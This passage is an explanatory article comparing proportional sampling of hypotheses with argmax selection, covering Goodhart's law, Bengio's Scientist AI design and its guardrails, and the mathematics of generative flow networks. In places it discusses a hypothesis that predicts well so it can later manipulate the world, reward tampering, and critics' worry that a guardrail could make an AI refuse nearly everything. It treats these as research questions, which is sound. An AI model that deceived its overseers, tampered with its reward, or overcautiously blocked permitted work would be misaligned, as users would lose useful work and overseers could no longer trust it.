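# Sampling Hypotheses in Proportion to a Learned Score, or Picking the Highest: How Far Sampling Protects Against Errors in the Score

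## What does it mean to sample hypotheses by score instead of picking the best one?

A program that searches for explanations of data gives each candidate a score, with higher scores for better explanations. It can then pick the candidate with the highest score, or it can sample one at random in proportion to the scores, so that a candidate with twice the score is drawn twice as often. The choice would matter less if the scores were right, but usually a neural network has estimated them from limited data, and some are much too high. Picking the highest score tends to select those overrated candidates. Sampling is one proposed protection, and it is part of Scientist AI, the proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains data and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals.

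### Scores and posteriors

A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the data. It can be a formula, a theory in words, or a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects). The system gives each hypothesis a non-negative number, called its score.

Bayesian statistics gives the score a precise meaning. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior, P(h), its plausibility before anyone has looked at the data. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability that the data D would have turned up if h were true. The score is the product of the two. Dividing it by the sum of the scores of all hypotheses h′ gives the posterior, the probability of h after the data have come in:

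P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) · P(h′)

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) scores a graph of how variables depend on one another by multiplying its prior probability by the likelihood of the data. This product is manageable to compute for any one graph, but converting it to a posterior probability means dividing by the sum of the products for all possible graphs, and ten variables already allow more than four quintillion graphs. Comparing two hypotheses does not require the sum, because it cancels when one posterior is divided by the other.

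A scoring error is the factor by which the score used differs from the score the hypothesis should have. Errors can accumulate over several steps. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) work on drug-like molecules. A neural network predicts the result of a laboratory test, which is itself a cheap stand-in for a clinical trial, and each step can introduce its own error.

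### Picking and drawing

Argmax selection takes the single hypothesis with the highest score. In his doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about this even when every score is exact. Observations alone often cannot distinguish between two causal graphs, because reversing one arrow swaps cause and effect but may fit the data equally well. Picking one graph then makes an arbitrary choice about the arrow's direction, and decisions that rely on it can be unsafe. The Bayesian alternative keeps all the hypotheses and averages their predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability.

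Proportional sampling draws each hypothesis with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all scores. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, that probability is the posterior, so averaging the predictions of many draws approximates the full Bayesian average without evaluating every hypothesis. Bengio, Jain and colleagues also wanted variety. Training a system to maximize the score often left them with only one or a few good molecules, which is a poor batch to send to a laboratory when the score is uncertain. Their generative flow network is a neural network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each one with probability proportional to its score.

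Deleu points out that Bayesian averaging assumes exactly one "true" hypothesis generated the data, and that the posterior typically concentrates on it as independent data accumulate. If the true hypothesis is not among the candidates, the posterior will usually concentrate on the closest candidate instead. Sampling accurately from that posterior then returns nearly the same wrong hypothesis every time, just as picking the highest-scoring one would.

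Raising every score to a power β before sampling makes it possible to move between proportional sampling and picking the highest score. β is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics. At β = 0 all hypotheses are equally likely. At β = 1 sampling is proportional to the score, so a hypothesis with twice the score of another comes up twice as often. At β = 10 it comes up 1,024 times as often, and as β grows without limit the procedure becomes argmax selection. People who use these samplers have practical reasons to raise β. In *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026), which tests such networks on designing RNA molecules that bind a target, β = 1 did markedly worse than the higher settings and β = 20 gave the best average score on one task. On another task β = 20 was unstable and β = 10 did best overall.

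### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general name for what goes wrong at the top of a ranking. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested for this effect in small simulated decision problems such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They gave a program a stand-in reward that blended the true reward with an unrelated one, then increased how hard the program optimized it, using a control that works much like inverse temperature. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased.

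A score can correlate well with quality on typical outputs and still be highest for the worst one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator produces three possible answers to a question 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has a lot of, and the rewards come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated over the generator's normal output, but picking the answer with the highest reward selects the rare one, which is the least acceptable.

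Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Most discussions of these mechanisms concern choosing actions or policies, and not all four carry over to choosing hypotheses.

The regressional form comes from noise. If a proxy equals the true value plus a random error, the top candidates rank highly partly because of quality and partly because of luck, so the winner will on average be worse than its proxy value suggests. Every imperfect score for hypotheses has this problem, but it is mild. When it is the only problem, Garrabrant advises still taking the option with the highest proxy value, because that option has the best expected quality. Sampling at random instead would lower the expected quality without protecting against this kind of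 noise.

Correcting the scores before choosing helps protect against errors in them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and a proxy adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. Ranking by the raw proxy puts the candidates that happened to gain 10 first. Someone who knows how the noise works can infer that a proxy value of 10.5 almost certainly comes from a true value of 0.5, and can undo nearly all of the damage. The correction often takes too much computation, and it is reliable only if the assumed model of the noise is right.

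The noise stays mild only if very large errors are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same "value plus error" model and find only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, proxy and value become negatively correlated among the top candidates, and selecting harder makes the outcome worse. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply results of this kind to selection among trained models, which are hypotheses in the statistical sense. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, and that the harmful one is a plausible default. Their argument relies on human preferences, the target for general-purpose AI, being hard to specify. The target for hypotheses is only sometimes hard to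 specify. Deleu can compare his samplers with the exact posterior when the graphs are small, but for theories in ordinary language it is hard to see what the comparison would be.

In the extremal form, the relation between proxy and goal changes at the top of the range. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Someone may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the extreme region may work differently, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design range. A network trained to score ordinary hypotheses will eventually be given a strange one, and if it overrates that hypothesis, a search for the highest score will find it. Garrabrant also puts many cases of overfitting in this category, where a model fits its training data but fails on new data. One remedy he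 lists is quantilization, drawing at random from the top fraction of a trusted base distribution.

Causal Goodhart is a problem for choosing actions but not for choosing hypotheses. It occurs when someone intervenes to raise the proxy and the goal does not improve, as when a person takes up basketball to grow taller. Garrabrant observes that the problem disappears if one only selects or samples among things that already have their proxy values. Choosing a causal graph does not change which causes operate in the world, so the choice cannot break the link between the graph's score and its truth.

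The causal form can return once hypotheses have consequences. Maier and colleagues describe models that change the data they learn from, such as a recommendation system that alters its users' habits. A research system does something similar when its top-ranked hypothesis determines which experiments are run next. A subtler case is a generator that learns to write whatever scores well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for that reward yields longer answers that are no better. They classify this as causal but expect it to look much like the regressional form in experiments, so the distinction matters little for hypotheses.

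The adversarial form needs another agent with its own aims. A graph over ten variables has no aims, so the only possible adversary there is a person who tampers with the data or the scorer. Richer spaces, where a hypothesis can be a whole computer program, are less safe because a program can contain something that plans. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search space is bound to contain elements that carry out adversarial strategies. Garrabrant's example is a hypothesis that predicts well for a while so that it can later manipulate the world through its predictions. Computing prior times likelihood carefully would not expose it, because its likelihood on the data so far really is high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

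*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the fourfold scheme. It argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and doubts that Goodhart meant anything like the regressional form. The doubt about the regressional form seems fair for hypotheses, since ordinary noise in the score is a reason to expect less of the top-scoring hypothesis but doesn't make it a bad pick. Only large, concentrated errors could justify not picking the hypothesis with the highest score.

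### An example with 1,001 hypotheses

Suppose a system has 1,001 hypotheses whose true scores sum to 100. Ten are sound and have a true score of 8 each, 990 are weak and have 0.02 each, and one is flawed and has 0.2. The system uses a learned score that is correct for every hypothesis except the flawed one, which gets 10, or 50 times its true score. The learned scores therefore sum to 109.8.

| Hypotheses | True score, each | Learned score, each | Chance that a draw by true score falls here | Chance that a draw by learned score falls here |
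|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sound | 8 | 8 | 80% | 72.9% |
| 990 weak | 0.02 | 0.02 | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| 1 flawed | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Argmax selection on the learned score always picks the flawed hypothesis, because it scores 10 and the sound ones score 8. Proportional sampling picks the flawed hypothesis with probability 10/109.8, or 9.1%, and picks a sound one nearly three-quarters of the time.

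That is a large improvement, but sampling only dilutes the error and does not remove it. Under a perfect score the flawed hypothesis would be drawn 0.2% of the time, so the error makes it about 46 times as likely as it should be, close to the full factor of 50. It is drawn only 9.1% of the time because of the combined weight of its competitors, mainly the 80 points that the sound hypotheses share. Fewer competitors would dilute the error less. In the example with three answers, drawing in proportion to reward alone would return the worst answer 37% of the time. Multiplying each reward by how often the generator produces that answer, which treats the generator as the base distribution, would cut this to 2.3%.

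If the score had no errors, argmax selection would always return a sound hypothesis, while proportional sampling would return a weak or flawed one in a fifth of draws. Sampling finds a sound hypothesis more often than argmax selection only if errors like this one occur in more than about 21.5% of problems, assuming the score is perfect in the rest. That threshold is lower if acting on a flawed hypothesis is much worse than wasting time on a weak one, as it often would be in safety work.

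The example favors sampling in other ways. It has only one flawed hypothesis, and adding nine more with the same inflated score would bring the flawed group to 100 points out of 199.8, or half of all draws. The example also keeps the inverse temperature at 1 and assumes that the sampler matches the right proportions exactly and can produce all ten sound hypotheses. A trained network only approximates those proportions and may never produce some of the ten.

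## Why does the Scientist AI proposal sample its hypotheses?

Scientist AI samples hypotheses so that it does not rely on a single explanation when the data support several, particularly when a rival explanation predicts that an action would do harm. In the essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argued that it would be too dangerous for a superintelligent AI to make confidently wrong predictions about harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a design to address this danger in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, revised the design in 2026, keeping the Bayesian goal but giving sampling a smaller role.

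### The 2025 design

The system has two parts. The first, the world model, is a neural network that generates hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a piece of a causal model, made up of some statements about the world, whether they are true, and which of them directly cause which others. The network should generate each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The prior favours shorter hypotheses, and in its standard form it halves with every extra bit needed to write a hypothesis down. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one has 1/1,024 of the other's posterior probability.

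The second part, the inference machine, answers questions. Its target is the Bayesian average, here for an answer Y to a question X:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, h) · P(h | D)

Under the proposal, another neural network, the inference machine, would learn to estimate the average directly from examples simulated from the world model's hypotheses. The paper compares this to Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. Hypotheses about the world may likewise be short even when their consequences are hard to work out. The world model needs real data to find these hypotheses, but the inference machine can train on as much simulated data as the computers can produce.

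Bengio and colleagues name generative flow networks among the methods for training such a system. With these methods, the training loss reaches zero only when the network matches the intended probabilities exactly, so more computing power should bring the network closer to a known target. This matters for safety because, in a system trained to maximize a reward, extra computing power may lead to high-reward behaviour that nobody wanted, such as tampering with the reward itself.

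That assurance applies only to the sampler, and the design itself can introduce errors into the scores. The likelihood of a large hypothesis has to come from the inference machine, which tends to underestimate it when the hypothesis takes a lot of computation to use. The authors give the example of quantum physics, whose equations become unusable for large molecules, so the system would come to prefer approximate chemical theories. They consider this preference sensible, and for molecules it is. But the same bias means that a true hypothesis can lose probability merely because its consequences are hard to calculate, and sampling in proportion to the lowered score would then produce it too rarely.

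The paper also concedes that researchers have tried these methods only on short hypotheses in narrow domains and that a trained sampler can miss good hypotheses altogether.

### The case for keeping many hypotheses

Suppose two hypotheses explain the data equally well. One gives a new chemical process a 40% chance of causing a serious accident, and the other gives it no chance. Averaging them puts the risk at 20%. Ordinary maximum likelihood training looks for a model that makes the observed data as probable as possible. That criterion doesn't favor either hypothesis or require keeping both, so training may settle on the second and give an estimate of no risk. Bengio and colleagues call such overconfidence a safety hazard, and they would use the averaged estimate in a guardrail that blocks an action when its probability of harm is above a set limit.

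Like Deleu's argument about causal graphs that fit the data equally well, this one would hold even if every score were exact.

Another of the proposal's arguments for sampling does concern errors. A planner that searches for the best plan inside a single learned model can find "false treasures", rewards that exist only because the model is wrong. Training an inference machine on simulations from that model can amplify rare errors in the same way. When plans are scored by averaging over many hypotheses, a false reward in one hypothesis counts only in proportion to that hypothesis's weight. In the earlier example with 1,001 candidates, the flawed hypothesis would have 9.1% of the weight instead of all of it. The proposal presents this argument as a direction for research and includes no experiment measuring the benefit.

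The Scientist AI proposal compares sampling hypotheses instead of picking the highest-scoring one to matching a reward instead of maximizing it. Generative flow networks are trained to match a reward. A model trained this way looks for all the ways the reward can be high, so a hypothesis generator trained this way should cover all the plausible hypotheses.

The same reasoning applies to the meaning of instructions. A rule against releasing dangerous material might or might not cover publishing a recipe for it. If the system assigns the broader reading a 30% probability, and publication would clearly break the rule on that reading, the estimated chance of a violation is at least 30%. An agent looking for a loophole would have to find an action that looks safe on every reading that has substantial probability. A loophole could still remain if bad scores give the intended reading too little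 weight.

### What changed in 2026

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide the system differently, into a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and a neutral estimator that assesses how probable they are. Only the estimator has to meet the highest safety standard. The generator may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them properly. They liken this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

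Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of this arrangement in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they call the two components the Explainer and the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement and a context, both in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and returns a probability. It is still trained to match the Bayesian posterior. It can answer in one step or use statements that the Explainer suggests as relevant.

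Suppose the question is whether a bridge will fail, and the Explainer outputs "the steel is faulty" as a statement to consider. The Predictor assigns that statement a probability of 20%, and assigns failure a probability of 50% if the steel is faulty and 1% if the steel is sound. The overall probability of failure is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10.8%. With many such statements, the system cannot work through every combination of true and false, so it draws truth values at random according to the Predictor's probabilities and averages the resulting estimates of failure.

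In the 2025 design, how often the world model produced a hypothesis represented how probable it was. In the new design, the Explainer suggests hypotheses and the Predictor assigns their probabilities, so suggesting faulty steel far too often does not make it more probable. The system still uses proportional sampling to draw truth values, but no longer to decide which hypotheses to consider. The Explainer can still cause errors if it never suggests faulty steel, because the system then has only the Predictor's quick answer to rely on.

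This arrangement relies entirely on the Predictor for scoring, so if the Predictor overrates a statement, the error goes straight into the average. The Predictor's probabilities also have to agree with one another, so the one-step answer to the bridge question should be 10.8% too. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains, a predictor that violates this rule gives different answers depending on how someone breaks up the question. The same paper cites earlier findings that language models violate even simpler rules of probability. The Scientist AI training objective is supposed to penalize such inconsistencies, which today's language models never had to avoid in training.

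Bengio and colleagues say little about how to train the Explainer. They describe it as a learned model that proposes relevant statements, and compare its output to the chains of thought that language models write. Their one firm requirement is that when a record in the training data says someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim being true as a possible explanation. This is so the Predictor learns to judge whether the claim is true as well as whether people make it. For the Predictor, they require only an objective whose unique minimum is the posterior. They no longer name a generative flow network objective for either component. They cite the causal-graph sampler by Deleu and colleagues in a footnote as an early implementation.

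The proposal is still concerned with overconfidence, under the name of epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement more than 95% when the true posterior gives it less than 90%, with a matching rule for low probabilities. Such failures provably become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, which is most of what one would want the proof to establish.

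### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause a disaster. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm (the logarithm of the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it does not). If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the total risk from using it behind this guardrail still exceeds a second limit.

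The authors sort Predictors into groups with nearly the same training loss and bound the chance of ending up with a dangerous one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks have random settings. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines because most of the result follows from assuming that C exists. The bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

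They argue that C is small because the training objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must all ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Training therefore never rewards the Predictor for steering events, although the Predictor may still learn to forecast them. They argue that R is small because a serious disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio (2025) illustrated this with Go in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper applies similar arithmetic to a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns, which takes 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If each has a 1% chance, all of them occur together with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

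That figure assumes the mistakes are independent, and the paper presents it only as an illustration. In a neural network, mistakes of the same kind tend to occur together. A Predictor that underrates slow psychological harm in general could make all 10,000 mistakes without anything resembling a plan. That Predictor would be dangerous by the theorem's definition, but such Predictors might not be rare. The paper's appendix concedes that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors coincide with the ways Predictors of similar loss commonly differ.

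The proof does not use proportional sampling. The bound applies both to a Predictor that answers in one step and to one that averages over the Explainer's suggestions. Bengio and colleagues also exclude "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or computing power, which include most of the scoring errors that sampling is supposed to dilute. They measure safety against the Bayesian posterior, so if there is too little data to reveal a hazard, a Predictor that matches the posterior will overlook it and still count as safe.

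Even if the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, the proposal must also assume that the guardrail keeps total risk down over the whole period of use. Small increases in risk can accumulate. If they simply added up, 1,000 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 would raise them by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Under the proposal, anyone deploying the system must check or assume that this does not happen. The proposal also does not cover deliberate misuse, attacks through crafted questions, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

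### Objections to the sampling argument

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether a system that only observes can learn causes, since correlations do not determine a causal model without added assumptions or interventions in the world. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find: causes generally precede effects, and people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that relying on these assumptions would make the system an index of human knowledge instead of a scientist. This problem may limit how much the system can discover, but it is not a reason to pick a single hypothesis. When two theories fit all past observations, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over both and leave the ambiguity unresolved.

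The most direct challenge to sampling came in *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a LessWrong discussion of Bengio's earlier essay. One critic argued that sampling would hardly improve on ensembling, which means training several networks from different random starting points and comparing their answers. The critic's reason was that each trained network is already roughly a sample from the posterior. Another commenter recalled a 2021 test at DeepMind in which a Bayesian classifier built on a large language model did no better than an ensemble. That is one person's recollection about a limited set of tasks, but the proposal's defenders offered no experiment with the opposite result.

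The main advantage of a generator over a small ensemble is that it can find hypotheses with low probability, which are worth knowing about when they predict catastrophic harm. An ensemble of four networks, a size that one participant described as common, has an 81% chance of containing no example of a hypothesis with 5% of the posterior, even if each network is a perfect sample. A generator that can draw hundreds of hypotheses with little compute would almost certainly produce it, provided that training had not left it out.

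The critic replied that paying attention to every unlikely hypothesis would paralyse the system, because some of them predict harm whenever humans would not understand what is happening, and these might not be very improbable. The objection is strongest against the rule in Bengio's original essay, which would forbid an action if any plausible hypothesis predicted major harm. Averaging is less strict, since a hypothesis with 2% of the weight can add at most two percentage points to the estimated risk, but that is still enough to block everything if the limit is 1%. A defender replied that an overcautious first-generation AI could do useful work, and that the greater risk was that programmers would loosen the limit until it became useful.

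Refusing to act can also cause harm. Another commenter gave the example of a trolley problem, where doing nothing lets people die. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. Their guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that situations where it is not need a separate analysis.

Several critics thought the hard part was finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm in the first place. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it has learned, when humans cannot check the answer, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Defenders said that a Bayesian system could learn many possible definitions of harm and act cautiously across all of them. A critic who had worked on similar ideas replied that including every possible definition would make the system safe but useless, and that choosing a good range of definitions looked about as hard as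 choosing a single good one.

Sampling cannot settle this dispute, because it only spreads probability over definitions the system already has, weighted by scores that may be wrong. In his 2025 talk, Bengio claimed that training on carefully labelled facts gives a partial answer. With enough data and computing power, he said, people could trust the system when it was confident, though it might still withhold something it knows. The 2026 paper likewise describes ELK as only partly solved.

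## How does a generative flow network learn to sample in proportion to a score?

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds each hypothesis step by step. Training adjusts the probabilities of these steps until the network samples finished hypotheses in proportion to their scores. Training does not require adding up the scores of all possible hypotheses.

### Building a hypothesis along a path

A tutorial by Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) uses the example of building a Lego boat. The builder starts with nothing, adds one block at a time, and ends with an "exit" action. Each stage is a state, and the sequence of states from the empty start to the finished object is a path. A causal graph starts as a set of variables with no arrows between them, and each step either adds one arrow or ends the construction. A neural network takes the partial graph as input and outputs a probability for each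 permitted step. The rules forbid any arrow that would close a loop, so every sample is a valid causal graph.

The states and steps form a branching network in which branches can rejoin. Probability moves through it like water through pipes: it enters at the empty start, divides wherever there is a choice, and drains out at the finished hypotheses. The amount passing along a step is that step's flow. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2021 paper on molecules, require the flow to satisfy one equation at every state s after the start:

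flow into s = score(s) + flow out of s

The flow-matching condition requires the flow into each state after the start to equal the flow out of it, including what drains away there. Nothing drains from an unfinished object, because its score counts as zero, while a finished hypothesis drains an amount equal to its score. The total flow entering at the start is therefore Z, the sum of all the scores. To draw a sample, the network begins at the start and takes each step with probability equal to the step's flow divided by the total flow through the current state.

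Suppose there are four hypotheses with scores 1, 3, 4 and 2. The first step chooses between a left branch, which leads to the hypotheses scoring 1 and 3, and a right branch, which leads to those scoring 4 and 2. The left branch has to carry a flow of 1 + 3 = 4 and the right branch a flow of 4 + 2 = 6, so Z = 10 and the first-step probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. On the left branch, the second step chooses the hypotheses scoring 1 and 3 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The hypothesis with score 3 is therefore sampled with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, which is its score divided by Z.

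The same thing happens in any network where the flows match, because the probability of passing through a state equals its flow divided by Z. This is true at the start, where both are 1. If it is also true of every state that leads directly into s, then the probability of reaching s through one of those states is that state's flow over Z, times the fraction of its flow that goes to s. This equals the flow on that step over Z, and adding up the steps into s gives the flow of s over Z. Repeating the argument outward from the start covers every state. The flow of a finished hypothesis is its score, so its probability is score/Z.

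In an untrained network, the flow into a state does not match the flow out of it. The training loss at each state is the squared difference between the logarithms of the inflow and the outflow. Logarithms are necessary because a step near the start may carry the combined score of billions of hypotheses, while a step near the end carries the score of one.

### Trajectory balance

Flow matching corrects one state at a time, so information about a finished hypothesis's score reaches the early steps slowly. In *Trajectory balance*, Malkin, Jain and colleagues proposed a loss computed over a whole path at once. This loss also needs backward probabilities, which give the chance that each possible previous state came just before the current one. For the Lego boat, they are the chances that each block was the last one added.

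Let forward(path) be the product of the forward probabilities along a path that ends in hypothesis x, and backward(path) the product of the backward probabilities along the same path. The trajectory balance equation is

Z · forward(path) = score(x) · backward(path)

and the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides:

loss(path) = [ log( Z · forward(path) / ( score(x) · backward(path) ) ) ]²

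Here Z is a single number that the network learns along with the probabilities.

In the tree above, each state has only one predecessor, so all the backward probabilities are 1. Suppose the network has the right Z and the right second-step probabilities but gives each of the two branches probability 0.5. For the hypothesis with score 3, the left side of the equation is 10 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 3.75 and the right side is 3. The loss is (log 1.25)², about 0.05, and reducing it lowers the left branch's probability from 0.5 toward 0.4.

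If the loss is zero on every path, the equation holds on every path, so we can add it up over all the paths that end at a given hypothesis x. The forward products on the left add up to P(x), the total probability of producing x, so the left side becomes Z · P(x). The backward products on the right add up to 1, because they are the probabilities of all the possible paths from x back to the start, so the right side becomes score(x). Therefore Z · P(x) = score(x). Since the probabilities of all hypotheses add up to 1, Z must be the sum of the scores, and the network samples each hypothesis with probability exactly proportional to its score.

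The proof requires zero loss on every path, but a large space has too many paths to visit. Training uses a sample of them, which need not come from the network's own current behaviour, and relies on the network to generalize to the rest. Because a program computes the scores, the supply of training examples is limited only by computing power. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the tutorial that "underfitting is the real danger" rather than overfitting, meaning that the network may be too small or too briefly trained to get the proportions right.

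### Hypotheses with more than one building order

The backward probabilities matter when different paths lead to the same object. Suppose each object consists of two pieces. Object X joins pieces A and B, which a builder can place in either order. Object Y joins B and C, and C can only go on after B. Both objects have a score of 1, so a correct sampler produces each half the time. The table compares drawing paths in proportion to the final object's score with drawing them in proportion to that score times the backward probability.

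| Path | Object | Score | Chance if drawn by score | Backward probability | Score × backward probability | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | X | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B, then A | X | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B, then C | Y | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Drawing paths by score alone produces X two-thirds of the time. The backward probabilities split X's score between its two paths, which brings the chances back to 1/2 each. To achieve this, the forward network starts with A a quarter of the time and B three-quarters of the time. After B, it adds A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3.

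Bengio and colleagues proved that a sampler that ignores this problem draws each object in proportion to its score times the number of ways to build it. A causal graph with k arrows has k! building orders, so the sampler would overdraw a ten-arrow graph by a factor of 3,628,800 compared with a one-arrow graph. This would have the same effect as a scoring error of that size, and it would always favour the more complicated hypothesis. An error that large would cancel the penalty that the 2025 Scientist AI design places on nearly 22 extra bits of length.

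Any choice of backward probabilities gives the right sampling probabilities, provided the forward network can match it. Deleu gives each arrow in a finished graph the same chance of having been the last one added, and proves that only one set of forward probabilities then satisfies the equations. Other choices may be easier to learn. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) studies problems in which some building orders make each next step much harder to predict than others do, and trains the network to find a good order.

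Causal graphs also allow a simpler training condition, because every partial graph is already a complete hypothesis. If G′ is the graph G with one more arrow, the condition is

score(G′) · back(G | G′) · stop(G) = score(G) · add(G′ | G) · stop(G′)

where stop is the probability of stopping at a graph, add the probability of adding that arrow, and back the backward probability. Z has disappeared, and only the ratio of the two scores matters. With the usual scores, adding an arrow into one variable changes only the part of the score that belongs to that variable, so *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* could compute each ratio cheaply.

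### GFlowNets and reward maximizers

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to maximize its expected reward. If the reward is the score, the best program builds the highest-scoring hypothesis every time, which is argmax selection. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus at each step for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the program's choices. The best program then draws each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the score, that probability is proportional to the score.

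That is proportional sampling when each hypothesis has only one path, as in the tree. When hypotheses have several paths, it is biased toward X, as the table shows, and researchers had concluded that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized learning were equivalent only for trees. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small correction removes this restriction. At each building step, the program also receives the logarithm of that step's backward probability as a reward. This adds log 1 + log ½ for each of the two paths to X, and log 1 for the path to Y. Taking exponentials gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1, the same weights as in the table. When the entropy bonus has a coefficient of 1, the best program for the corrected reward is exactly the GFlowNet with those backward probabilities.

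In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024), Deleu, Nouri and colleagues extended the proof to rewards that arrive partway through construction. They also found that trajectory balance is the same loss, up to a constant factor, as Path Consistency Learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The two methods performed about equally well in their tests on small networks of variables, causal graphs with five variables, and evolutionary trees. Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with no GFlowNet counterpart, usually did worse on the causal graphs and trees, so the equivalence does not make every reinforcement learning algorithm a good sampler.

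The equivalence also changes how to read early experiments that favoured GFlowNets over reinforcement learning. Tiapkin and colleagues note that the 2021 comparisons gave the reinforcement learning programs no reward for intermediate steps and did not hold the entropy coefficient at 1, so those programs learned the wrong distribution. Once these problems were corrected, the reinforcement learning algorithm Munchausen DQN found more distinct high-scoring groups of molecules than any of the GFlowNet methods they tested.

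A GFlowNet is therefore a reward maximizer whose reward includes an entropy bonus. In the four-hypothesis tree, a program that always builds the top hypothesis receives log 4, about 1.39, and no bonus for unpredictability. Proportional sampling receives log 10, about 2.30, in reward and bonus together, more than any other behaviour. Tiapkin and colleagues prove the general rule that a program's total is log Z minus its divergence from the target distribution over paths, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. Increasing this total therefore brings the program closer to proportional sampling, not to always picking the highest score.

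That supports the Scientist AI proposal's distinction between matching a reward and maximizing one, but only as a distinction between objectives. The protection depends on one coefficient. Lowering it to 0.1, with the path corrections scaled to match, is the same as sampling at an inverse temperature of 10. Any algorithm that optimizes the same total well gives the same protection, not only a GFlowNet. The proofs also assume that each building step has a single known result. That is true of adding an arrow to a graph but not of acting in the world, where Deleu and colleagues found no agreement on how to guarantee proportional sampling.

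### Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference

Long before GFlowNets, statisticians had a standard way to sample from posteriors, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the hypotheses. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current causal graph, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it with probability equal to the new score divided by the old. Z cancels in that ratio too. If the walk continues long enough, it visits each graph in proportion to its score.

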